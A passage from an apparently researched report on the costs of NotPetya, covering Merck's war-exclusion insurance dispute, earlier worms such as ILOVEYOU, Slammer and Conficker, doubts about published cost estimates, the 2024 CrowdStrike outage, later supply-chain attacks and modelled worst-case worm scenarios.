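Merck tried to recover its losses from its property insurers. It had 26 policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. They were "all risks" policies, which cover any cause of damage that they do not specifically exclude, and they counted corrupted data and software as physical damage. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion (Carrier Management, 2023), roughly twice the loss in its accounts. An insurance policy can define a loss differently from company accounts, so the two figures need not match, but the gap is another reason to be careful with any single figure for Merck.

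Most of Merck's insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for NotPetya. Merck sued in August 2018.

The insurers had a serious argument, because the exclusion applied in peacetime and covered "hostile" as well as "warlike" action, so its wording seemed to reach beyond ordinary war. An insurance trade association told the court that the exclusion covered any unfriendly act by a state. Governments had also used the language of war. When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, its Foreign Office said the world had entered "a new era of warfare" (Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

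A group of law professors and former government lawyers replied that "war" and "hostilities" are legal terms for the use of armed force between states, and that the US government had carefully avoided extending them to cyberattacks. They argued that the Foreign Office's phrase was rhetoric and had no bearing on what an insurance contract meant.

The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It found that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything similar, and that the insurers knew cyberattacks by states were becoming more common and could have changed their wording, but had left it virtually the same for years. Merck was therefore entitled to assume that the exclusion meant traditional warfare. The law firm DAC Beachcroft called this judgment "sparsely reasoned" in *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023).

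The appeals court upheld the decision on 1 May 2023 and held that the exclusion required military action. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) notes that ill will alone did not make an act "hostile or warlike". The trial court had not needed to decide whether Russia was responsible. Even undisputed attribution to the Russian military would not have been enough for the insurers, because the exclusion also depended on the kind of act.

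By then Merck had settled with many of its insurers, but Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reported that eight had not settled. About $699 million of cover was still in dispute, just under 40 percent of the total. The remaining insurers took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court but settled in January 2024, before the court heard arguments. The terms are confidential, so outsiders do not know how much of Merck's loss the insurers paid.

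Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich American, which had cited a war exclusion to refuse a claim of about $100 million. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018, and the two companies settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, without a ruling on what the exclusion meant. The law firm DLA Piper also took action against its insurer, Hiscox, over a refused claim of several million pounds.

Insurers' payouts changed who bore the cost of NotPetya but not the total, so adding them to the losses companies reported before insurance would count the same money twice.

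### The new exclusions

After the Merck appeal, lawyers for both policyholders and insurers said that insurers might rewrite their policies (Gross, 2023, *Merck's War Exclusion Appeal Win May Shift Policy Language*). Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had already told its insurers in August 2022 to add a new exclusion to specialised cyber policies that started or renewed from 31 March 2023. These policies must exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. They must also set out how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was behind an attack.

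Merck's policies were property insurance, not dedicated cyber insurance. From 2020, Lloyd's required property policies to state clearly whether they covered cyber losses. An insurer can now exclude such losses entirely, leaving the customer to buy separate cyber insurance.

The new cyber exclusion may not have let insurers refuse claims over NotPetya. They would have had to show that Russia was behind the attack and that the attack had significantly impaired Ukraine. The evidence of national damage is largely officials' early guesses. Lloyd's also lets insurers choose whether to cover computers outside the impaired country, so a company with most of its infected machines in the United States might have a valid claim under one policy and none under another. If a worse attack clearly crippled a country, the exclusion would be easier to apply, and the affected companies would bear more of the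 loss themselves.

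## Earlier worms that infected more machines

NotPetya infected an estimated 664,000 computers. Several earlier worms reached millions, but most did not damage their victims' files. Richard Pethia, who ran a US centre that helps organisations respond to computer attacks, told Congress in November 2003 that few worms did anything except spread (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Computer Viruses*, 2003). He expected worms that deleted or corrupted data to follow, but the next major one was WannaCry, more than thirteen years later.

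### ILOVEYOU

ILOVEYOU spread through email attachments in 2000, at first to only a few people. It permanently corrupted documents and sent passwords to its creator, and later variants wiped the whole hard drive. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017 and class only four as data-damaging: ILOVEYOU, WannaCry, NotPetya and SirCam, a 2001 email worm that tried to delete files under certain conditions.

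Halstead and Righetti put ILOVEYOU's infections at about 50 million, which may be too high. According to Pethia, the internet connected about 171 million computers in 2003. It connected fewer in 2000, when the worm spread, so 50 million infections would have been well over a quarter of them. A Business Week article in the hearing record says that ILOVEYOU "affected" tens of millions of computers, which could include many whose owners received the email but never opened the attachment. But even a tenth of the usual figure would be more than seven times NotPetya's total.

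The creator apparently released the worm to prove his hacking skill. One study of malware development estimates that it took one person about two weeks to develop. Warnings could slow its spread, as with other email worms.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread without any user action by exploiting a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. It started shortly before 5:30 a.m. UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. That rate was about 500 times WannaCry's. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet.

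Slammer spread this fast because the whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. Each machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average, limited only by its internet connection. Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in 2001, had to contact each possible victim and wait for an answer before it could send the attack, and its infections took 37 minutes to double. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were using so much of the network's capacity that they slowed the worm's own growth.

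Moore and colleagues saw 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer and treat this as a minimum. The worm's code for picking random addresses had mistakes, so each copy could search only part of the internet, and some never contacted the networks the researchers were monitoring.

Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic knocked out network connections and database servers. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed and the worm interfered with elections. Within an hour many network operators were blocking the type of traffic it used, which was safe because few important services relied on it. Blocking relieved the networks but came too late to prevent infections. Microsoft's patch, released six months earlier, would have prevented them.

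Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version of the worm could have erased the infected machines' hard drives. That would have destroyed data on about a ninth as many machines as NotPetya infected, though many of the erased machines would have been database servers that other computers depended on.

### Conficker

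Conficker was the older worm most like WannaCry. It appeared in 2008 and spread between Windows computers through an exploit that Halstead and Righetti class as elite. A Ukrainian criminal group built it to assemble a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker can control remotely.

Halstead and Righetti count about 10 million Conficker infections. Webster (2009), in *Conficker's estimated economic cost?*, cites a lower figure of 3.5 million from the Conficker Working Group, an alliance formed to fight the worm. The figures may differ partly because they were taken at different times, as the number of infected machines rose and fell.

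The group never used the botnet for a major attack because Conficker had spread so widely that security researchers worldwide were watching it, and the group feared prosecution. In April 2009 the worm was still infecting new machines. Its creators could presumably have sent the infected machines a program to erase their files, so their own caution prevented much greater damage.

### Who wrote the worms

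Thirteen of the 17 worms on Halstead and Righetti's list appeared between 1999 and 2004. Individuals probably wrote most of these, but the evidence is firm for only a few. Halstead and Righetti attribute Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser to individual hackers and think that individuals probably wrote five more, including Slammer, SoBig and MyDoom. A group calling itself the Indian Snakes released Yaha to retaliate against Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian websites. The creators of the other four are unknown.

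The creators' motives varied. Sasser's creator, like ILOVEYOU's, seems to have wanted to show off his skill. The man behind Melissa, an email worm that clogged networks in 1999, claimed that he had not meant to cause so much damage. By 2003, people were also making money from worms. SoBig spread by email to more than a million computers and used them to send spam. Its sixth version, SoBig.F, accounted for about one in every 16 emails on the internet that August, according to an Economist report that Pethia cited. *Just Say No to Viruses and Worms* (Zetter, 2003) reported that SoBig.F shut itself down in September because its creator had programmed it to. MyDoom infected about 500,000 computers in 2004 and used them to flood the websites of two software companies, Microsoft and SCO, with traffic. Some people blamed angry open-source programmers, but its creator may have wanted money.

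Spammers need infected computers to keep working, which may be one reason these worms did not destroy data. That does not explain why people who only wanted to show off also left data intact.

The earlier worms took so little work that one person could write one. One study estimates that ILOVEYOU took two weeks, Sasser two months and MyDoom eight months. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a year of work by developers with state-level skills.

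Microsoft's response to the early worms made later ones harder to write. In 2003 it introduced a regular schedule for patches and a filter for unwanted email, which stopped more than 90 percent of spam by 2004. That year it also changed the default update setting in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Most of the early worms had relied on email or on flaws that already had patches, so these changes protected many of the computers that similar worms could have infected.

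Writing worms also became riskier. Virus Bulletin's *Four arrests and a congressional hearing* (2003) reported that four alleged malware writers were arrested that September, and in November Microsoft offered $5 million in rewards for information about others. Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the technical barriers, and the timing supports them, since major worms by individuals stopped soon after Microsoft's changes. But the arrests and rewards came at almost the same time, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

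### Nine worms ranked above NotPetya

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) has the fullest list of what these worms cost. Johansmeyer searched public sources for cyber events since 1998 that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He set the threshold low to include as many cases as possible. He found 24 events and 93 estimates of their cost, from 20 sources, and chose one figure for each event.

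His figures put nine older worms above NotPetya. The table compares them with the infection counts from Halstead and Righetti.

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | What it did besides spreading | Cost in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | More than 1 million | Sent spam | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 500,000 | Flooded chosen websites with traffic | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | 7 million | Disabled antivirus software | $39.6 billion |
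| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 50 million | Corrupted documents | $32.3 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | Unknown | Tried to flood Pakistani websites | $21.7 billion |
| Swen | 2003 | 1.5 million | Disabled antivirus software and firewalls | $18.1 billion |
| Mimail | 2003 | 21,000 | Flooded anti-spam websites | $17.5 billion |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 1 million to 50 million | Flooded websites for a fee | $17.5 billion |
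| Conficker | 2008 | 10 million | Built a botnet that was barely used | $15.9 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 664,000 | Destroyed data | $13 billion |

Some of these cost estimates are hard to believe. Before adjusting for inflation, Johansmeyer puts Mimail at $8.9 billion, which is more than $400,000 for each infected machine. The same calculation gives $76,000 per machine for MyDoom and about $15,000 for NotPetya, which made whole computers unusable. Mimail's infection count may be much too low, but it would have to be nearly 30 times higher to bring the cost per machine down to NotPetya's.

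The $9.1 billion figure for Conficker also does not measure the damage the worm caused. The analysis that Webster reports extrapolated from the average cost of earlier attacks, then added the cost of fighting the worm and buying protective software. It also gives a total of about $200 million if Conficker infected only 200,000 machines, or $1,000 per machine. At that rate, $9.1 billion implies about nine million infections. The Working Group's count of 3.5 million would reduce the total to $3.5 billion, and even that assumes Conficker cost as much per machine as worms that people had actually used.

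Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of his sources are popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which rarely explain where their numbers came from and may copy one another. He excluded outliers using "common sense". For Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and accepts that people could fairly call this guesswork. For Nimda, a 2001 worm, he had two doubtful estimates and took the higher one.

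He relies heavily on mi2g, a British security company that published some of the largest figures. He trusts it over other sources for SoBig, Klez and Swen, and its estimate for MyDoom is close to his. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, compared mi2g's figures with those of Computer Economics, a consulting firm. The two firms agreed fairly closely on Slammer and exactly on ILOVEYOU, at $8.75 billion. But mi2g put SoBig at $30.9 billion and Computer Economics put it at $1.1 billion. For Klez, the figures were $14.9 billion and $750 million.

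Cashell and colleagues suggest that the firms may have defined the attacks differently, for instance by counting several versions of a worm as one. Outsiders could not check because both firms kept their models secret. Both also sold security services, so they stood to gain from alarming figures. Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues (2006) make this criticism of mi2g in *Economic Analysis of Cyber Security*. Johansmeyer acknowledges the accusations against the company but suggests that criticism from other experts is a sign of its credibility, which is a poor reason to trust a model that nobody can examine.

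The company's own figures also changed. Johansmeyer cites mi2g's February 2004 estimate of $38.5 billion for MyDoom. By June the figure was $22.6 billion, according to a list in *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004), a post to a forum for network engineers. MyDoom would still rank above NotPetya on the later figure, but a fall of about 40 percent in four months shows how unsettled the estimates were.

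### SoBig and Melissa

Estimates of SoBig's cost varied widely at the November 2003 hearing. Pethia and the chairman, Fred Upton, both said that SoBig.F had cost over $500 million. Another member of Congress, Gene Green, put the cost of SoBig at $3 billion or more, and Paul Gillmor's written statement put it at almost $30 billion. Anna Eshoo, also a member, said that all of that summer's worm attacks had cost nearly $2 billion, which was less than Green's figure for SoBig alone.

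Johansmeyer lists this hearing as a source, but his range for SoBig, $30 billion to $37.1 billion, leaves out the hearing's two lower figures and the $1.1 billion from Computer Economics. If he had used any of these three figures, SoBig would have fallen well below NotPetya in his ranking instead of coming first.

Melissa's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million of damage, and the FBI gives the same figure. Other sources put the cost at $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. Johansmeyer excluded the FBI's number as an outlier and chose $1.3 billion. He may be right that $80 million is too low, since a plea agreement sets a minimum that both sides accept and need not cover every victim. But it is the only figure for Melissa that comes from a legal process, and at $80 million the worm would fall far below the threshold for his list.

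Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. One reason is that mi2g's figures grew much faster than the losses reported in a yearly survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute, a professional association. Reported losses rose 1.6-fold between 1999 and 2003, while mi2g's figures imply a 46-fold rise. If the 1999 total was right and losses grew as in the survey, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, compared with $120 billion on mi2g's figures.

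This calculation is only a rough check. The 1999 total is uncertain, as Melissa shows, and Cashell and colleagues point out that the survey's respondents were not a representative sample. In 2003 three-quarters of respondents reported losses, but fewer than half could quantify them. The survey provides stronger evidence against mi2g's growth rate than for the $4 billion figure.

The heavy use of mi2g's estimates also makes the dataset less reliable on trends. On Johansmeyer's figures, 82 percent of all losses since 1998 came before 2005, and he concludes that such events have become rarer and less severe. But the mi2g estimates he cites date from 2003 and 2004, so they could inflate only the early years. This is a reason to think the bias changed over time, although Halstead and Righetti, who are sceptical of the individual figures, see none. The dataset also includes a worm only if somebody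 has published a large enough estimate of its cost. The number of major worms probably did fall, given improvements in email filtering and patching, but their cost may have fallen much less than the dataset suggests.

### Whether any of them cost more than NotPetya

Johansmeyer's main argument is that cyber catastrophes have been manageable compared with natural disasters, which cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. If his totals are too high, the true losses were even smaller and his argument is stronger. But his list deliberately leans towards high estimates, so it cannot establish which worm cost the most, particularly when its figure for NotPetya comes from a White House estimate and its figures for older worms come from mi2g and popular articles.

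The available estimates don't reliably show that any older worm cost more than NotPetya. SoBig and Klez rank above it only on estimates 20 to 30 times higher than a competing firm's. The estimates that place MyDoom, Swen, Mimail and Yaha above it come from mi2g or are close to mi2g's, and Conficker's cost was extrapolated from other attacks.

ILOVEYOU is the most plausible exception, because it damaged files on very many computers. If it infected 50 million, the $8.75 billion damage estimate is $175 per machine, which is believable for some lost documents and a few hours of work. In today's money, the total would exceed NotPetya's $13 billion. But the infection count may be too high, and the Business Week article put the damage at only hundreds of millions of dollars, less than Merck alone lost to NotPetya.

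## The CrowdStrike outage and other costly events since 2017

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, nearly 13 times Halstead and Righetti's figure for NotPetya. There was no attacker, nothing spread between computers, and the machines kept their data. The outage therefore gives some idea of the cost of briefly losing a very large number of computers.

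### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60 percent of the Fortune 500, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). Falcon runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can detect which programs start and which files change. An error in the kernel can stop the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. Falcon also loads early in startup to catch malware that launches then, so a computer with a faulty copy could crash again each time it restarted.

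CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Falcon also received new detection rules, which are data rather than code and tell it what behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike released these without a staged rollout, and customers had little control over when they arrived.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rules caused the crash. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. A rule can leave a field open, so that any value matches. The test rules and the first four live ones all left the 21st field open, so the missing value caused no trouble for months. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required something specific in that field.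 When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

An automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker, too, was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on this checker and the success of the earlier rules, and did not test the new rule in Falcon itself. Even a small trial would probably have exposed the fault, because the fault crashed computers so quickly.

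CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The rule did not affect Windows machines that were offline for those 78 minutes, or any Macs or Linux computers.

### Airlines, banks and hospitals

The outage hit less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that other people depend on. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), a study by a company that monitors and insures against cloud failures, finds that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, including all six airlines. Software companies suffered less because their cloud servers mostly run Linux. Of the more than 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier outages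 had affected more than 1,000.

Five American airlines grounded flights. Most had recovered by the end of the weekend, but Delta still accounted for about two-thirds of the world's cancellations on Monday 22 July (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, 2024). The outage had disrupted the system that matches Delta's crews to its planes, and the company had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to its chief executive (RTTNews, *Delta Air Reportedly Expects CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $500 Mln*, 2024). Delta reported no cancelled flights on the morning of Thursday 25 July, six days after the update (Delta, *July 2024 operation*, 2024).

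At several banks, employees had trouble logging in and customers could not access their accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* reports that the outage also affected some emergency call centres, police and fire systems, fire alarms and broadcasters.

The effect on American hospitals is better documented, because researchers were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found that 759 of 2,232 hospitals lost at least one internet-facing service immediately after the update. They could identify 239 of the 1,098 failed services as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as test systems and donation pages,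 or impossible to identify.

This method can detect that a service stopped answering, but not whether a doctor needed it or a patient came to harm. Some failures may have had other causes, although the timing makes CrowdStrike the likely cause of most. One of the two scans, which normally found about six failures a day, found 128 on 19 July. Of the services whose recovery the researchers timed, about 58 percent were back within six hours and 8 percent took more than two days.

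### How staff repaired the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad rule within 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed still had a copy. A restarted computer sometimes downloaded the corrected file before it crashed again, so not every affected machine had to be repaired by hand, although Tully and colleagues write that each one did.

ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, by Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), who work there, reports that most machines recovered after a restart and that 729 needed a technician. The technician started the computer in Safe Mode, a reduced version of Windows often used for repairs, entered a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, deleted the faulty file and restarted normally. Some computers would start only from a USB stick, and the hospitals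 had to completely reinstall the software on about 250 devices.

The update reached ECU Health in North Carolina just after midnight, when few people were using the computers. At noon, it could have been considerably worse for patients. The update crashed only about a third of the 700 servers that gave staff access to patient records and other applications, so the records system kept working. Nurses could also use their phones to give out medicines when the nearest computer was down. ECU Health closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first crashes.

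### Estimates of the loss

Delta's loss is the best-documented part of the total. In a filing to the US securities regulator, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity (2024), the airline estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue, mainly because of refunds and compensation, and had $170 million in extra expenses. Cancelling 7,000 flights saved Delta about $50 million on fuel, so the net cost was about $500 million. Delta said it was pursuing CrowdStrike and Microsoft for at least that sum.

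Estimates for the whole outage come from models. Parametrix puts the direct loss to the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes the largest shares to health care ($1.94 billion), finance ($1.15 billion) and airlines ($0.86 billion). The $5.4 billion averages $44 million for each of the 124 companies that Parametrix counted as disrupted, or about $11 million per company across the whole Fortune 500. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) mistakenly describes $44 million as the average per Fortune 500 company.

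Guidewire's *The Financial Impact of the CrowdStrike Global IT Outage* (2024) gives a lower range of $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. It counts only losses from interrupted business. Parametrix's total is three times as large, even though it leaves out smaller companies, most foreign ones and knock-on losses.

Johansmeyer uses the $1.7 billion in his list of costly cyber events, arguing that insurers expected to pay only about $1 billion and that the total cost of other recent events was not far above the insured loss. But insured losses are a poor guide to the cost of this outage. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, explains that cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many organisations were working again by then. The $1.7 billion also looks low beside Delta's loss, since it leaves only $1.2 billion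 for all other organisations combined.

The Parametrix total fits Delta's figure better, because it includes $860 million for airlines, which leaves $360 million for the other five airlines. Its largest item, health care, is harder to check. Most of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues timed were back within hours, but the Fortune 500 health companies also include insurers and drug distributors. The worldwide loss was probably a few billion dollars, and no source supports a more exact figure.

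Guy Carpenter estimated that insurers would pay between $300 million and $1 billion for the CrowdStrike outage. It chose the most similar hypothetical cyber disasters from risk-modelling companies' catalogues and adjusted them for the Windows versions affected, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the outage. It counted only lost business, at the victims or at companies that relied on them, because nobody had to restore stolen or encrypted data or deal with a ransom demand. It then ran the calculation at several levels of severity. The result is a reasonable early guess, but it is based on models of hypothetical events rather than actual claims.

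CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, expected insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion and thought the outage might be the largest insured cyber loss in 20 years. A year later, insurance sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

### Comparison with NotPetya

| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
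| Machines affected | About 664,000 | About 8.5 million |
| Route | A tax program's update system, then from machine to machine | An update sent directly to each machine |
| Speed | Seven minutes to spread through Maersk; new organisations infected for over three hours | 78 minutes from release to withdrawal |
| Data | Destroyed | Intact |
| Recovery | Nearly two months at Maersk | Hours for most hospital services, six days for Delta |

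CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by 29 July. That figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes machines that never crashed. The recovery was still far faster than Maersk's after NotPetya.

The outage cost $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion, or roughly $200 to $640 per machine. NotPetya cost about $15,000 per machine, or about $4,500 at the bottom of the GovAI cost range. Some of this gap may reflect which companies each event affected, but the main reason is surely that CrowdStrike's customers could restart their computers with their data intact.

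An attacker with control of CrowdStrike's updates might have done far more damage, but not just by repeating the company's mistake. The faulty rule made Falcon read the wrong part of memory but did not let anyone write to it, so it could not have erased a disk. New code could have, but CrowdStrike released new code in stages, which would have given it some chance to notice an attack. However, Cho and colleagues point out that the company can also reconfigure Falcon remotely in real time.

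Attackers have entered networks through widely used software before. In *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), GAO, the US government's auditor, compares the outage with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers entered several federal networks through widely used network-management software. NotPetya's creators used M.E.Doc in much the same way. Guy Carpenter writes that the CrowdStrike event would have had a far greater impact if it had been malicious. Yet it estimates that ransomware directly hitting a widely used operating system would cause $600 million to $2 billion in insured losses, only about twice its estimate for the outage.

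### Change Healthcare and other shared suppliers

Change Healthcare handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter its network through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity, the head of its parent company, UnitedHealth, later told Congress. They stole data and then released ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems to contain the attack, so hospitals and pharmacies across the country could not send claims in the usual way. The company paid a $22 million ransom. Dennis and colleagues cite a figure of 190 million people affected by the data breach.

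The attackers needed to break into only one company because so much of the health system depended on it. Johansmeyer puts the cost at $1.6 billion, the top of a range that UnitedHealth forecast in April 2024. UnitedHealth's full-year results put its cost at about $3.1 billion, so Johansmeyer's figure is too low, as is his maximum of $1.7 billion for any event since NotPetya. Neither the forecast nor the reported cost includes the losses of hospitals and doctors. UnitedHealth lent them roughly $9 billion while their payments were delayed, but most of that covered late payments rather than losses.

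S&P Global (2025) groups the attack with several other failures of a shared supplier. In June 2024 ransomware at CDK Global, whose software many American car dealers use, cost those dealers about $1 billion. In 2025 an attack on MUSE, a system several airports shared, disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Guy Carpenter counts five such medium-sized events between May 2023 and July 2024, including CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare. It thinks several in one year could together cost insurers more than 10 percent of their cyber premiums, about as much as they expect from a single extreme event.

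The 2023 theft of data from users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, is the only one of these events with a published estimate as high as NotPetya's. The estimates run from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion, but they multiply the number of stolen records by a standard cost of $165 each. Johansmeyer tests this formula on two victims that lost 1.2 million records apiece, which gives a loss of $198 million for each. For Wilton Re, a fairly small insurer, that would be nearly 80 percent of a year's life and health premiums. For Nuance, a medical transcription company, it would be almost twice its inflation-adjusted loss from NotPetya, even though NotPetya stopped its services and the MOVEit theft only copied data. Insurers told Johansmeyer that the whole event cost less than $1 billion, which is much more plausible.

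### Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped for about five weeks and began to reopen in stages on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

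Most of these organisations had no infected computers. A company that makes seats or brake parts for one carmaker loses its sales when that carmaker's production line stops, and may run out of cash before it restarts. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover, partly to protect its suppliers. After NotPetya, by contrast, the infected firms' suppliers had no measurable loss, perhaps because the stoppages were shorter and many of the firms could still take deliveries.

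Jaguar Land Rover reported £196 million in exceptional costs from the attack for the quarter to September, about a tenth of the estimated £1.9 billion total. The company's figure excludes profit lost on cars it did not build. The £1.9 billion includes lost production and the effects on suppliers and dealers, but it was modelled while the company was still recovering, assuming that production would not return to normal until January 2026. Some buyers will also have waited for their cars, so some sales were delayed rather than lost.

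### Shai-Hulud and the absence of another NotPetya

None of these events involved a worm that spread between companies. Neither Johansmeyer's list, which covers events up to 2025, nor Halstead and Righetti's includes a worm after NotPetya. Self-spreading malware still exists, but the best-known recent example, Shai-Hulud, was built mainly to steal.

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library from which programmers download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and published what it found online. If it found a key that let the programmer publish packages on npm, it added itself to those packages and released them as new versions. Anyone who installed one of these could pass the worm on. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages.

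The worm could spread only through people who publish code, and a person or an automatic system had to install an infected package. npm's central operator could also delete the infected versions, whereas no central operator could delete NotPetya from the company networks it had entered.

A second version of the worm in November 2025 copied stolen secrets into more than 25,000 code repositories, according to the security company Wiz. If it could find no way to steal credentials or spread further, it tried to delete the user's files. Its creators apparently meant this as a last resort, since a computer with working credentials was more useful to them intact. With a small change to that condition, the worm would have destroyed files on every programmer's computer it reached.

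## Estimates of a worst-case worm

Small changes would have made Shai-Hulud and several earlier worms far more destructive. Slammer could have erased disks, Conficker's operators could have wiped millions of machines, and WannaCry's creators could have left out the check that let a researcher halt it. Studies from 2004, 2019 and 2026 estimate the cost of a worm without such limits. Their main figures range from $50 billion for the United States alone to $193 billion for the world. The 2026 study relies heavily on the 2019 one, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

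### A formula from 2004

Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the study of Slammer, made the earliest of these estimates in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). They imagined a well-funded attacker exploiting a widely used part of Windows, such as file sharing, to do as much economic damage to the United States as possible.

Their formula treats each infected computer as a separate loss and adds the losses up. In simplified form:

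*damage = computers infected × (repair cost + lost working time + chance of losing data × value of the data + chance of ruined hardware × cost of replacing it)*

The hardware term accounts for malware that overwrites the built-in program that starts a computer, as the Chernobyl virus did in 1998. The owner may then have to replace a part, whereas NotPetya's victims could reinstall Windows on the same machine.

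Weaver and Paxson concluded that a plausible worst-case worm could do $50 billion or more of direct damage. For example, damage of $1,000 to each of 50 million computers would give that total. They called their estimates approximations at best. The total would be much lower if the worm reached half as many machines or if each repair took half as long. The figure leaves out indirect losses, such as those of a factory whose supplier has stopped delivering.

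"A Worst-Case Worm" correctly identified Windows file sharing as a route of attack, which EternalBlue exploited thirteen years later. The weaker part of the paper's formula is its assumption that the millionth infected computer costs as much as the first. That assumption is also a problem for the 2026 estimate.

### The Bashe scenarios

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) describes a hypothetical criminal organisation in south-east Asia that hires six programmers to build the most disruptive ransomware yet. CyRiM is a Singapore-based research project on cyber insurance, partly funded by Lloyd's. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies wrote the scenario as a stress test for insurers, not as a forecast.

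The worm arrives just before New Year in an email that appears to come from the company's payroll department and offers a year-end bonus. Once an employee opens the attachment, the worm encrypts other computers on the company's network and demands a $700 ransom for each. It also forwards the email to everyone in the victims' address books. Like the email worms of the early 2000s, it needs someone to click before it can enter a new company, but it then spreads through the company's network on its own, as WannaCry did.

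CyRiM modelled three versions of the attack but gave a number of machines only for the mildest. Halstead and Righetti inferred the machine counts for the other two from the number of companies.

| | Mildest | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices running a targeted operating system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected, depending on size and sector | 1–9% | 2–16% | 3–21% |
| Number of companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
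| Machines infected | 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Payload | Encrypts files | Encrypts files | Encrypts files and erases backups |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

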